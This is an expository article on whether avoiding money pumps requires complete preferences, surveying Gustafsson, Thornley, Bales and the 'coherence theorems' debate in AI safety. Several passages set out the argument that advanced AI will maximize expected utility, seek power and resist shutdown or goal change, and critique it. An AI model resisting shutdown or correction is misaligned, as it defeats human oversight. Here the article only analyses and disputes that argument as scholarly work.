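# Whether avoiding money pumps requires complete preferences

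## Incomplete preferences and money pumps

In decision theory, the standard account of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences, is expected utility theory. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks options by their probability-weighted average utility. Preferences can fit this theory only if they are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Many philosophers and economists doubt that people's preferences are complete, and some doubt that they ought to be. A common argument for completeness, the money-pump argument, tries to show that an agent with incomplete preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free. The dispute reached AI safety through the claim that capable AI systems will come to maximize expected utility because any other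 agent is vulnerable to sure losses.

These options are usually called prospects. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of expected utility theory, defines a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes. A final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. A job offer, for example, is a prospect because it comes with some chance of promotion and some chance of redundancy. Most examples in the debate use prospects with only one possible outcome, so probabilities can be ignored.

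### Indifference and preferential gaps

Theorists usually start from a single relation, "at least as preferred as", and define the other preference relations from it. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if X is at least as preferred as Y but Y is not at least as preferred as X. The agent is indifferent between X and Y if each is at least as preferred as the other, and has a preferential gap between them if neither is. Completeness is the axiom that the agent has no preferential gaps between any two prospects.

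The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), argues that an agent can lack a strict preference between X and Y in two ways. It can be indifferent between them, or it can have a preferential gap. The two can look the same when the agent has to choose, because in either case it may sometimes take X and sometimes Y. Thornley distinguishes them by how the agent responds to small changes in the options. A sweetening of a prospect is the same prospect made slightly better in some respect the agent cares about, and a souring is the same prospect made slightly worse. Any sweetening or souring of either option gives an indifferent agent a strict preference, but some leave an agent with a preferential gap still without one. For example, someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will strictly prefer whichever pot receives an eleventh, while someone torn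 between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be just as torn when the egg comes with a dollar.

Gustafsson stipulates this resistance to small changes, since it does not follow from the definition of a gap. Without it, the distinction between gaps and indifference would not matter in practice. An agent that maximizes expected utility would be no easier to exploit if all its indifferences were relabelled as gaps. So if souring either of two prospects, however slightly, would make the agent prefer the other, he counts the agent as indifferent between them, whatever the label. He also distinguishes a gap from an unfinished comparison. A person who has not yet compared two flats does not have a gap between them for that reason alone. She has one if, were she to compare them, she would rank neither at least as high as the other.

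Suppose an agent can take a job at a law firm (A) or a job in an orchestra (B). Let A+ be the same law job with $1,000 more in pay, and A- the same law job with $1,000 less. The agent strictly prefers A+ to A and A to A-. But a $1,000 difference doesn't settle the choice between law and music, and the agent has a preferential gap between B and each of the three law jobs. An extra $200,000 might well settle it, since a preferential gap only has to persist under some changes to the options.

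No single utility function u fits these preferences, if a higher number is to mean a strict preference and equal numbers the lack of one:

1. The agent has no strict preference between A and B, so u(A) = u(B).
2. The agent has no strict preference between A+ and B, so u(A+) = u(B).
3. It follows that u(A+) = u(A), but the agent strictly prefers A+ to A, which requires u(A+) > u(A).

A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences, although a single function cannot. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a theory parallel to the standard one for agents whose preferences have gaps. Later, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* proved that, under a technical condition on the set of prizes, a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences over lotteries that satisfy the other standard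 axioms. One prospect is at least as preferred as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. For the two jobs, two functions are enough. One, which puts the weight on pay, assigns 9, 10 and 11 to A-, A and A+ and 5 to B. The other, which puts the weight on music, assigns 1, 2 and 3 to the law jobs and 8 to B. Both functions rank A+ over A and A over A-, but they disagree about how B compares with each law job, so the agent has a preferential gap between B and each of them.

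### Reasons to think that preferences have gaps

Doubts about completeness go back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who set out the standard theory in the 1940s. They conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither say which of two things they prefer nor call them equally desirable. Aumann thought that completeness, like other axioms, was inaccurate as a description of real life, but he added that "we find it hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". *Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues, 2018) quotes both passages. In one of Aumann's examples, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is very likely to come up, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. There need not be an exact probability at which the preference flips and the person is indifferent. More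 plausibly, there is a range of probabilities over which the person neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between them.

The best-known case for incomplete preferences is the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz gave it its familiar form in 1986, using the example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. So they are not equally good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the version about preferences to a hint in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and to an argument that Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa.

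*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) identifies a hidden premise in this argument. Inferring "A+ beats B" from "A and B are equal" requires assuming that a strict preference for A+ over A, together with indifference between A and B, yields a strict preference for A+ over B. This assumption is one part of transitivity, the requirement that preferences carry over along a chain. The paper proves that the argument is valid for a given trio of options if and only if the agent's ranking of the trio meets this condition. It also describes two related arguments, each of which requires its own part of transitivity. One uses a small worsening instead of an improvement, and the other uses a change that leaves the agent indifferent. In the paper's example of the latter, a music lover enjoys two Bob Dylan concerts in Amsterdam equally and has no strict preference between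 the first night and a performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, yet strictly prefers the second night to the opera.

If one drops transitivity instead, an agent could be indifferent between A and B and between A+ and B, yet still prefer A+ to A. Its preferences would be complete and contain no cycle of strict preferences, and A+ would still be at least as preferred as each of the other two jobs. Van Hees and colleagues conclude that the small-improvement argument does not establish incompleteness by itself. An observer who learns only that the raise does not make the agent prefer A+ to B cannot tell whether the agent's preferences are incomplete or its indifference is intransitive.

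The argument regains most of its force under a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency. This condition forbids any chain of "at least as preferred as" steps from X to Y when the agent strictly prefers Y to X. The intransitive agent just described violates it, because such a chain runs from A through B to A+. An agent that satisfies the condition must have a gap somewhere among the three jobs, but the condition does not determine whether the gap is between A and B or between A+ and B.

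There is some reason to prefer the interpretation on which preferences are incomplete. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues borrow an example from the economist David Kreps in which a consumer ranks 4 cans of beer and 11 bottles of wine above 3 cans and 10 bottles, but cannot compare either bundle with 20 cans and 6 bottles. When forced to choose, the consumer sometimes takes the 3 and 10 over the 20 and 6, and at other times takes the 20 and 6 over the 4 and 11. Preferences inferred directly from these choices violate transitivity, even though the consumer's underlying judgements are transitive but incomplete.

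Other replies to Raz concern the value of the careers rather than an agent's preferences between them. John Broome holds that it is vague which career is better. Others hold that one career is better, or that the two are equal, but that we are not in a position to know which. Ruth Chang, who named the small-improvement argument, thinks it reveals a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par", and so does not show that the careers cannot be compared. Whichever reply is right, an agent's own ranking may still have the structure of the law and orchestra example, and the money pump arguments concern that ranking.

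### Money pumps and looking ahead

The classic money pump exploits cyclic preferences, not incomplete ones. It dates from a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. In Gustafsson's retelling, a candidate holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a good deal more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that because it has more prestige for a little less money. But she prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship, again for the prestige. The dean charges her $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, she has her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the assistant professorship again.

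The story counts against her preferences only if two conditions hold. First, whenever she strictly prefers one contract to another, she must be willing to pay some sum, however small, to swap the second for the first. Otherwise she could avoid losing money by never paying. Second, she must know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you is not necessarily a sign of irrationality.

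She can use that knowledge to avoid the money pump. A decision tree can represent the series of offers, with a node for each choice, a branch for each option and a prospect at the end of each path. She can then reason by backward induction, predicting her choice at the last node and using that prediction to choose at the earlier ones. Suppose that only the last exchange, from associate back to full professor, carries a fee. If she reached it, she would pay, since she prefers the full professorship to the associate one even after the fee. Accepting the middle offer would therefore lead to a full professorship minus the fee. She prefers the assistant professorship to that, so she would decline the middle offer. Knowing this, she accepts the opening offer, becomes an assistant professor and pays nothing.

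Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, rule out this escape by changing the order of the offers. The dean first offers to let her keep the full professorship for a fee, which would end the series. If she declines, he offers the associate post in exchange for the full professorship, and if she declines that too, he offers the assistant post. She would accept the last offer. She would therefore accept the second, because she prefers the associate post to the assistant post. So her first choice is between the full professorship minus the fee and the associate post, and she pays the fee, although she could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers. Earlier pumps against agents who look ahead had to assume that such an agent would still expect to choose rationally after making an irrational move. This argument doesn't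 need that assumption, because every move that backward induction recommends ends the series.

Backward induction relies on the principle that the evaluation of the options at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, what the candidate turned down earlier doesn't matter when she considers the last offer.

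Philosophers distinguish three general approaches to choices that unfold over time. A naive chooser follows whichever plan looks best now without considering whether she will stick to it. She may plan to exchange twice and stop at the associate post, then make the third exchange once she gets there. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and takes them into account when she decides, as the candidate did. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out even if she later prefers to depart from it. She could refuse all the dean's offers and keep her contract, but she would have to turn down a post that she prefers at that moment. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to choose against one's own present preference. He also describes a milder policy of keeping to a plan as long as one does not prefer to abandon it. This policy does not help someone with cyclic preferences, who does prefer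 to abandon the plan, but it can help someone with a preferential gap, who has no such preference.

### The single-souring tree

The simplest pump aimed at incomplete preferences comes from Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 volume on incommensurable values. Suppose I have hot tea, and you offer me coffee for it. I cannot compare the two, so I may accept. Before I drink the coffee, you offer to exchange it for tea that is slightly less hot and fresh than my first cup. I cannot compare this tea with the coffee either, so I may accept again and end up with worse tea than I had. Chang used the case to challenge philosophers who think that a choice between incomparable things can be justified. She argued that they must explain how practical reason keeps people from becoming "merit pumps".

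The tree for the two jobs has two nodes and three endings. The agent starts with the law job A and knows the whole tree in advance.

- At node 1 it can keep A, which ends the matter, or move on to node 2.
- At node 2 it can take A-, the law job with $1,000 less, or B, the orchestra job.

At node 2, the agent has a gap between A- and B, so its preferences permit either. At node 1, it compares A with a future that may bring B. It does not prefer A to B, so this comparison does not rule out moving on. But if it moves on and then takes A-, it ends up with A- when it could have kept A, a job it strictly prefers. That course of action is a dominated strategy, meaning that another available course would have given the agent something it strictly prefers.

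An agent that was indifferent between A and B would not run this risk, because the missing $1,000 would make it strictly prefer B to A-, and it would take B at node 2. With a preferential gap, the missing $1,000 need not create a strict preference, and this makes the loss possible. The loss also doesn't require cyclic preferences. Van Hees and colleagues remark that Suzumura consistency prevents money pumps, since it excludes every cycle that contains a strict preference. The agent with the two job offers satisfies that condition, but it can still take the losing path if it considers each node separately.

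The agent may take the losing path but doesn't have to. It could keep A at node 1, or take B at node 2, without acting against any of its preferences. Gustafsson therefore classes the tree as a non-forcing money pump, in which no losing step is irrational on its face but at least one is not required. In a forcing pump, such as the reordered series of professorships, each losing step is required. A would-be exploiter can't rely on a non-forcing pump, because he may only end up exchanging an orchestra job for a law job, which may neither benefit him nor harm the agent. Backward induction doesn't help the agent much either, because the agent has no preference at node 2 from which to predict its choice.

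The loss can exceed $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who moves from music to a slightly worse legal career, then to a slightly worse musical one, and so on, with every move permitted. One reply is that careers reward commitment, so the reasons for taking up either one are also reasons not to keep switching. This does not apply to the tea drinker. Broome's more general reply is that someone who repudiates an earlier choice is not necessarily irrational, even if she ends up worse off than she could have been. He is puzzled instead by someone who endorses both decisions at the same time. In the single-souring tree, however, the agent can see both decisions before it makes either, so if it sets out to give up A and then take A-, it has not changed its mind.

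Both sides of the later dispute accept that the tree does not force a loss. Gustafsson builds a longer tree to argue that preferential gaps are irrational. Thornley holds that an agent can keep its gaps and avoid every such loss by taking account of what it has already turned down.

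## What the cited theorems prove

The single-souring tree exposes one kind of agent to one kind of loss, and doesn't force the loss on it. Writers on AI safety have often made a much more general claim, which they attribute to mathematics. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley sets out their reasoning as two premises and a conclusion:

1. There are "coherence theorems", according to which any agent that is not representable as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
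2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

An agent is "representable" in this sense if its choices fit the pattern, even if it never calculates any utilities. Those who use the argument usually add that such agents are likely to acquire power and resources, and to resist people who try to shut them down or change their goals. This added step connects a point about the structure of preferences to the case for thinking advanced AI dangerous.

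Thornley traces the claim to Steve Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), which aims to derive the expected utility theorem from "a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Omohundro uses "vulnerability" to mean something that causes a system to lose resources without any benefit. He repeated the claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, developed it further. He wrote in 2015 that an agent whose choices fit no consistent utility function will do things like paying a cent to throw a switch and another cent to throw it back. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), he compared the theorems to many spotlights trained on a single mathematical structure, and gave Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem as examples of the serious versions. Thornley checked what these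 and the other cited theorems prove, and concluded that premise 1 is false.

### Theorems about preferences

The best known of the cited theorems is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which has four axioms about an agent's preferences over prospects. Below, pX + (1−p)Z is the prospect that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

- **Completeness:** the agent has no preferential gaps.
- **Transitivity:** the relation "at least as preferred as" carries over along a chain, so that whenever it holds from X to Y and from Y to Z, it also holds from X to Z.
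- **Independence:** if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1, it strictly prefers pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z.
- **Continuity:** if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that it strictly prefers pX + (1−p)Z to Y, and Y to qX + (1−q)Z.

Independence means that an agent who prefers the better-paid law job to the ordinary one still prefers it when each job comes with the same chance of the same other outcome. Continuity means that the agent would accept a small enough risk of any outcome, however bad, for the sake of something better.

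According to the theorem, an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. The usual construction of the utility function shows why completeness is needed. It assigns utility 1 to a prospect that the agent likes at least as much as any other, and utility 0 to one that it likes no more than any other. The utility of the orchestra job is then the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between the job and a gamble with a p chance of the best prospect and a 1−p chance of the worst. An agent with gaps in its preferences may have no such p. It might prefer the gamble when p is above 0.8, prefer the job when p is below 0.5, and neither prefer one nor be indifferent in between, so that no single number is the right utility for the job.

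This theorem implies that an agent with incomplete preferences is not an expected-utility maximizer. But it doesn't cover trades, sequences of choices or losses, so it leaves open whether such an agent will come to any harm. Money-pump arguments are meant to settle that question. They need extra premises about how an agent chooses over time, such as Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability, and their conclusions are only as secure as those premises. Gustafsson defends a claim about what rationality requires, whereas the AI argument needs a prediction about what advanced systems will do.

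The theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey are similar in kind to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given, while Savage derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among acts whose results depend on the state of the world. For example, if an agent would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow, Savage counts the agent as thinking rain more likely. His first axiom requires a complete and transitive ranking of all acts. The theorem of the mathematician Ethan Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replaces acts, states and outcomes with propositions, including propositions about what the agent does. It also assumes a complete ranking, and neither theorem involves dominated strategies.

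### Theorems about belief

Dutch book arguments concern sure losses. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a net loss. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60 per cent confident that it won't. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. The two tickets cost her $1.20 and pay exactly one dollar between them, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. In general, a bookmaker can sell an agent such a set of bets if and only if its credences, or degrees of belief, violate the axioms of probability. A second version of the argument covers learning. An agent avoids a sure loss if and only if it updates by conditionalization, which means that when it learns E, its new credence in any claim equals its old credence in that claim given E.

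These results constrain beliefs but not preferences. The agent with the two job offers can meet these constraints in its credences about promotion and redundancy and still have a preferential gap between law and music. The standard argument also assumes that the agent has one price for each ticket, at which it would either buy or sell. That is close to assuming that it can compare every ticket with every sum of money.

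Cox's theorem is less relevant because it involves no bets or preferences. It shows that if degrees of belief are numbers that satisfy certain conditions, such as conditions on how belief in a compound statement depends on belief in its parts, then they have the same structure as probabilities.

### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is the most promising candidate because it links dominance directly to expected utility. It concerns policies, which specify an action for each observation the agent might make. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, no available policy dominates the agent's policy if and only if the agent's policy maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability.

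For example, a traveller can take an umbrella, a leaky coat or nothing. The umbrella has utility 5 if it rains and 4 if it stays dry, the coat has 4 and 3, and going without has 0 and 8. The umbrella dominates the coat, so the coat never has the highest expected utility, whatever the chance of rain. Neither alternative dominates the umbrella, and it maximizes expected utility if the probability of rain is at least 4/9. The general proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in the various circumstances. Since the agent can also randomize between policies, the available points form a convex set, one with no dents or holes. If no point dominates the chosen one, some flat surface touches the set at the chosen point, with the rest of the set on one side. The coefficients in the equation of that surface, scaled to add up to 1, are the probabilities.

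The theorem therefore derives probabilities from the absence of dominance, but it takes utilities as given. Each coordinate is a utility, and an agent has a real-valued utility for every outcome only if its preferences are complete and transitive. For an agent with preferential gaps, there are no points to plot, and so no surface from which to read off probabilities. So Thornley holds that the theorem doesn't apply to such an agent. The theorem is compatible with the agent pursuing dominated strategies or avoiding them all.

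### Where Omohundro's derivation assumes completeness

Omohundro's 2007 paper differs in offering its own derivation. An agent with cyclic preferences will pay to go round in circles, so an agent without vulnerabilities has no cyclic preferences. The error is in the next step, where Thornley finds that Omohundro mistakes the absence of cycles for transitivity and then treats any transitive relation as a total order, which ranks every item above or below every other.

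The agent with the two job offers shows why neither follows. Its strict preferences are transitive and contain no cycle, but B has no place in its ranking of the law jobs. To get from "no cycles" to a ranking that a utility function can express, Omohundro also needs completeness, which here means that the agent either ranks B against each law job or is indifferent between them. Nothing in the argument about vulnerabilities supports that premise.

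Thornley also finds that Omohundro overlooks continuity. Omohundro describes his argument about choices involving chance as a simpler variant of one the economist Jerry Green published in 1987. But Green assumed all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except independence, and even then claimed only "a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence.

### The dispute over the term

Many early replies objected more to the post's title than to its account of the theorems. Habryka, commenting on *There are no coherence theorems*, called the title wrong, since the cited results are real theorems and bear on whether agents act coherently. He compared them to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining ranked votes satisfies a short list of conditions. He argued that one could similarly announce that "there are no voting impossibility theorems", because nobody has shown that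 every voting system must meet those conditions, and accuse everyone who has used the phrase of an error. Nuño Sempere thought that such a critic might have a point, because approval voting, in which people tick every candidate they find acceptable, is not subject to Arrow's theorem.

Thornley answered that people could reserve the term for whatever they liked. Without the word "coherence", premise 1 is still false, because the theorems it describes don't exist. He also defended his definition as the ordinary one, quoting several writers who had described the theorems that way. He has the stronger case on this point. If a coherence theorem is defined more loosely, as any result that derives some property of an agent from some principle, there are plenty of them, but the argument about AI no longer works.

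Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to Thornley's claim that money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions and theorems do not. Shah replied that theorems typically have the form "suppose X, then Y", and asked what X was if not an assumption. He offered a small theorem of his own. Suppose that for every pair of possible worlds, an agent has a sum it would pay to move from the first to the second, and that no round trip ever costs it money overall. If it would pay $2 to move from world 1 to world 2, and $1 to move from world 2 to world 3, then it must demand payment to move from world 3 back to world 1. Otherwise someone could lead it through all three worlds repeatedly and collect at least $3 each time.

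Thornley accepted that this was a theorem, but said it showed only that the agent's preferences aren't circular. Shah had pointed out that the theorem assumes completeness, since it supplies a price for every pair of worlds. He also defended the earlier writers more broadly, arguing that any plain-English summary of a theorem omits some of its conditions, which are often in the definitions, and that readers shouldn't expect a full list. Thornley agreed about summaries in general but thought completeness was easy to include. They eventually agreed that an agent that has complete preferences and does not pursue dominated strategies must be representable as maximizing expected utility. Shah added that he and others had already criticized the argument on essentially these grounds, and Thornley agreed that the underlying point was the same.

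On LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, one commenter proposed to supply the missing theorem by combining money pumps with the complete class theorem. A money pump against cyclic preferences would establish transitivity. To establish completeness, the commenter would swap any two goods the agent couldn't compare, in whichever direction helped complete a pump, since an agent with no preference between them would presumably not object. The complete class theorem would then give expected-utility maximization.

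Thornley rejected both halves. The pump against cycles establishes acyclicity, the absence of any loop of strict preferences, but the complete class theorem needs transitivity of the relation "at least as preferred as". If an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C, its preferences are acyclic but not transitive. Gustafsson's pump for transitivity assumes completeness, so it can't be used to help establish completeness. As for the second half, an agent may decline the exchange that would complete the pump. It can lack a preference against a trade without being disposed to accept it every time, and if it refuses anything worse than an option it has already turned down, it will stop before it loses. The combined argument fails as a theorem because it needs a premise about what agents do at their preferential gaps, and that premise is the point in dispute.

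Another reply in the comments to *There are no coherence theorems* was that nobody had claimed anything so strong. It is easy to imagine an extremely powerful AI that obeys all the axioms except in one tiny matter that will never come up. No utility function could represent its preferences, but this would make no difference to anyone worried about the AI. The commenter didn't think the writers Thornley quoted would deny this.

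Thornley answered that he was attacking a weaker claim than the commenter supposed. The claim is that for every agent not representable as maximizing expected utility, there is at least one situation in which it will pursue a dominated strategy. One can believe this without thinking the situation will ever arise, and Katja Grace, whom he quotes, explicitly allowed that it might not. If an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies in every possible situation, even this weaker claim is false. As the commenter's example shows, the argument leaves open how much incompleteness an agent would need before anyone noticed. Thornley conceded elsewhere in the discussion that an agent with a single gap in its preferences would differ very little from an expected-utility maximizer. He added that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that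 one with many may behave quite differently.

### What remains without completeness

Without completeness, the other axioms still determine a good deal. The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok puts a set U of utility functions in place of the single function. If X gives each outcome x the probability p(x), and Y gives it the probability q(x), then

X is at least as preferred as Y if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

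The agent strictly prefers X to Y if every function in U gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y and at least one gives X a higher one. It is indifferent if every function gives X and Y the same expected utility, and it has a gap if one function favours X and another favours Y. If the functions in U differ only in zero point and unit, there are no gaps and the result reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

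The formula also applies to gambles, using the two functions given earlier for the law and orchestra jobs. An even chance of A+ or B has an expected utility of 8 on the function that gives more weight to pay and 5.5 on the one that gives more weight to music. An even chance of A or B has 7.5 and 5. The first gamble is higher on both functions, so the agent strictly prefers it, as independence requires. A- for certain has 9 and 1, so the first gamble is lower than A- on one function and higher on the other, and the agent has a gap between them.

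Aumann's earlier result was weaker. It provides a single utility function that gives X a higher expected utility than Y whenever the agent strictly prefers X, but X can also have the higher expected utility when the agent doesn't prefer it. In the example of the two jobs, the function that favours pay meets Aumann's condition, yet it scores A at 10 and B at 5 although the agent has no preference between them. An observer therefore can't tell from the numbers alone whether the agent has a preference or a gap. Robert Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006) extends the approach to agents whose beliefs are also indeterminate. Under suitable axioms, a set of pairs, each with a probability function and a utility function, represents their preferences.

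So an agent with gaps can be as orderly as an expected-utility maximizer in every respect except completeness. But these theorems describe its preferences and don't determine its choices. When the utility functions disagree, the agent prefers neither option, and if it chose freely in such cases, it could still take the losing path through the single-souring tree. Whether it avoids the loss depends on what further rule it follows.

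### From the theorems to predictions about AI

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) divides the argument into three premises and rejects all of them. The first is that an agent that violates any of the four axioms could be offered a series of trades leading to a guaranteed loss. The second is that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least roughly as capable as humans across cognitive tasks, will not be exploitable in this way. The third is that knowing an AI maximizes expected utility would help us predict what it does. Even a true version of the first premise would not be enough to predict how advanced AI will behave.

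Bales argues that the first premise fails for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would take B for certain over any gamble between A and C, however slim the chance of C. Let A- be A minus a penny, with the agent still preferring A- to B. By transitivity, it prefers A- to every such gamble. It will therefore pay a penny to remove any risk of C, whether that risk is 10 per cent, 0.01 per cent or smaller still. This may look unwise, but the loss isn't guaranteed, because an agent that kept the gamble might have ended up with C. Bales adds that a well-designed system might behave this way. For example, a system that gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people would accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it.

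This point also affects the statement Shah and Thornley agreed on. An agent with complete preferences can violate continuity in this way and never suffer a sure loss, even though no ordinary utility function represents its preferences. The statement holds only if one assumes, as the complete class theorem does, that the agent's utilities are real numbers.

In a footnote, Bales says he suspects, contrary to Thornley, that the exploitability argument for completeness succeeds in his setting, where the aim is to model an AI's behaviour and "preference" means a disposition to choose one option over another. He does not develop the argument, and says he can't do justice to the issue in the paper. He also notes that some formal models require neither continuity nor completeness, but worries that models with so few constraints might be of little help in predicting what an AI will do.

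Bales uses company boards to argue against the second premise. Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X, so a board of the three that votes by majority has cyclic preferences. Many companies decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, presumably because they lose little by being exploitable in practice or because majority voting has other advantages. To exploit an AI's preferences, someone would have to know them, want to exploit them and have the right goods to trade. Most real exploitation relies on threats, false information or better knowledge of the market, and satisfying the axioms does not protect against these.

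Making an AI immune to money pumps by training its preferences to fit the axioms uses training that could have improved something else, such as its grasp of finance. Computing expected utilities over finely described states of the world is also intractable, although approximations may be feasible. In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, Jan Kulveit raised a similar difficulty for completeness, saying that real agents have too few resources to compare everything with everything. Habryka replied that perfect Bayesian reasoning is just as unattainable. This reply suggests that completeness and Bayesian updating are both idealizations, which leaves open how closely a capable system would approach either. Bales thinks the pressure towards competence will probably bring AI systems closer to expected-utility maximization than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often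 meet, but not all the way.

Bales's objection to the third premise is more fundamental, because it concerns what counts as an outcome. Suppose someone pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. These trades maximize expected utility if an apple now and an apple later are different outcomes with different utilities, even though the trades look like a cycle. Any behaviour maximizes expected utility under a utility function that rewards exactly the actions the agent performs. Bales concludes that the claim "AI will maximize expected utility" has no content until someone restricts the allowed utility functions, and that justifying a restriction would require substantial knowledge of the AI.

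The same problem undercuts a defence of premise 1 made on LessWrong. One critic of Thornley argued that decision theory treats agents as black boxes, so an agent that avoids money pumps by remembering its past choices effectively has complete preferences. Thornley replied with an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is pursuing a dominated strategy and we might expect it to change, but if it cares about whole sequences of trades, it may be getting what it wants. Anyone using a coherence argument to predict that such an agent will change therefore has to specify what its preferences are about. Once they do, the agent's preferences among those things can still be incomplete.

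*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a LessWrong post of May 2026, applies this freedom to the last step of the argument, from utility maximization to danger. It grants for the sake of argument that useful AIs will have utility functions, but argues that these need not cover only the material state of the world. A utility function can range over an agent's whole history, including its own actions. For example, given a trading program that pursues only profit, one can define a second agent that gets utility 1 for doing whatever the first would do if that is legal, and for making no trade if it isn't. This agent maximizes expected utility and stays within the law. Chess programs are superhuman even though they consider only legal moves and don't try to hack the game or gain resources outside it.

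Such constructions show that expected-utility theory permits constrained agents, but they don't show that anyone can train them, which the post treats as a practical question. Judging whether an action was acceptable is slower than judging its results, just as a court ruling takes longer than calculating a day's profit. Training an unconstrained agent first and then a second one to imitate it within limits might roughly double the cost of training. AI companies that depend on public trust have reasons to accept that expense, though the post predicts that those reasons will weaken as systems approach superintelligence and people give them broader tasks. It also reports that the inference from exploitability to dangerous maximizers was very common in AI safety about ten years earlier, and that its author no longer knows how many people accept it.

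## The argument that preferential gaps are irrational

The theorems assume completeness, so deriving it from the avoidance of sure losses requires a money pump that works against agents with preferential gaps. Gustafsson tries to supply one. He agrees that the single-souring tree doesn't force a loss, and argues that a rational agent with gaps would avoid one there by keeping what it has. He then builds a longer tree in which the same caution makes the agent pay for nothing. His argument doesn't assume any other axiom of expected utility theory, and he later uses completeness to defend some of them.

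### Why the single-souring tree is not enough

An exploiter can't rely on the single-souring tree, since the agent may exchange the law job A for the orchestra job B and then refuse A-, the law job with $1,000 less. The tree is also weak evidence against the agent's preferences. Gustafsson points out that rationality may require more than acting on one's preferences, and that such a further requirement could block a non-forcing pump without conflicting with any preference. If the requirement forbids one of the two losing steps, an agent can obey it, keep its gaps and never lose. To show that the gaps themselves are at fault, he has to work out which step the requirement forbids and then show that obeying it doesn't keep the agent from losing.

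Gustafsson thinks that when an agent has a preferential gap between two options, rationality neither permits nor prohibits choosing either one, so both choices are merely "not irrational". Many people would say instead that rationality permits both. The difference doesn't affect his argument, which requires only that an agent with a gap between B and A- would not be irrational to choose A- when those are the only options left.

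### Finding the irrational step

Suppose the agent knows the whole decision tree, moves on from A, and then takes A-. It ends up with less than it could have kept. This violates the Principle of Unexploitability, which forbids an agent that knows its decision problem from paying for what it could have kept for free. But the agent made two separate choices, first to move on and later to take A-. To criticize either choice, Gustafsson needs a principle that connects a sequence of choices to the individual choices in it.

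His Principle of Rational Decomposition is that if an agent whose beliefs and preferences are not irrational makes a sequence of choices that violates a requirement of rationality, at least one of those choices is irrational. He argues that if only the sequence were irrational, the agent would not do anything wrong at any moment. A ban on the sequence could not then guide the agent, which can only ever make the choice in front of it. If the ban instead applies to the last choice, because that choice completes the sequence, then the last choice is irrational and the principle holds.

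Similar principles about acts performed together have familiar counterexamples, in which doing both acts is the worst option even though each is permissible on its own. Gustafsson replies that these examples work only if the agent decides about both acts on a single occasion, rather than first about one and then about the other.

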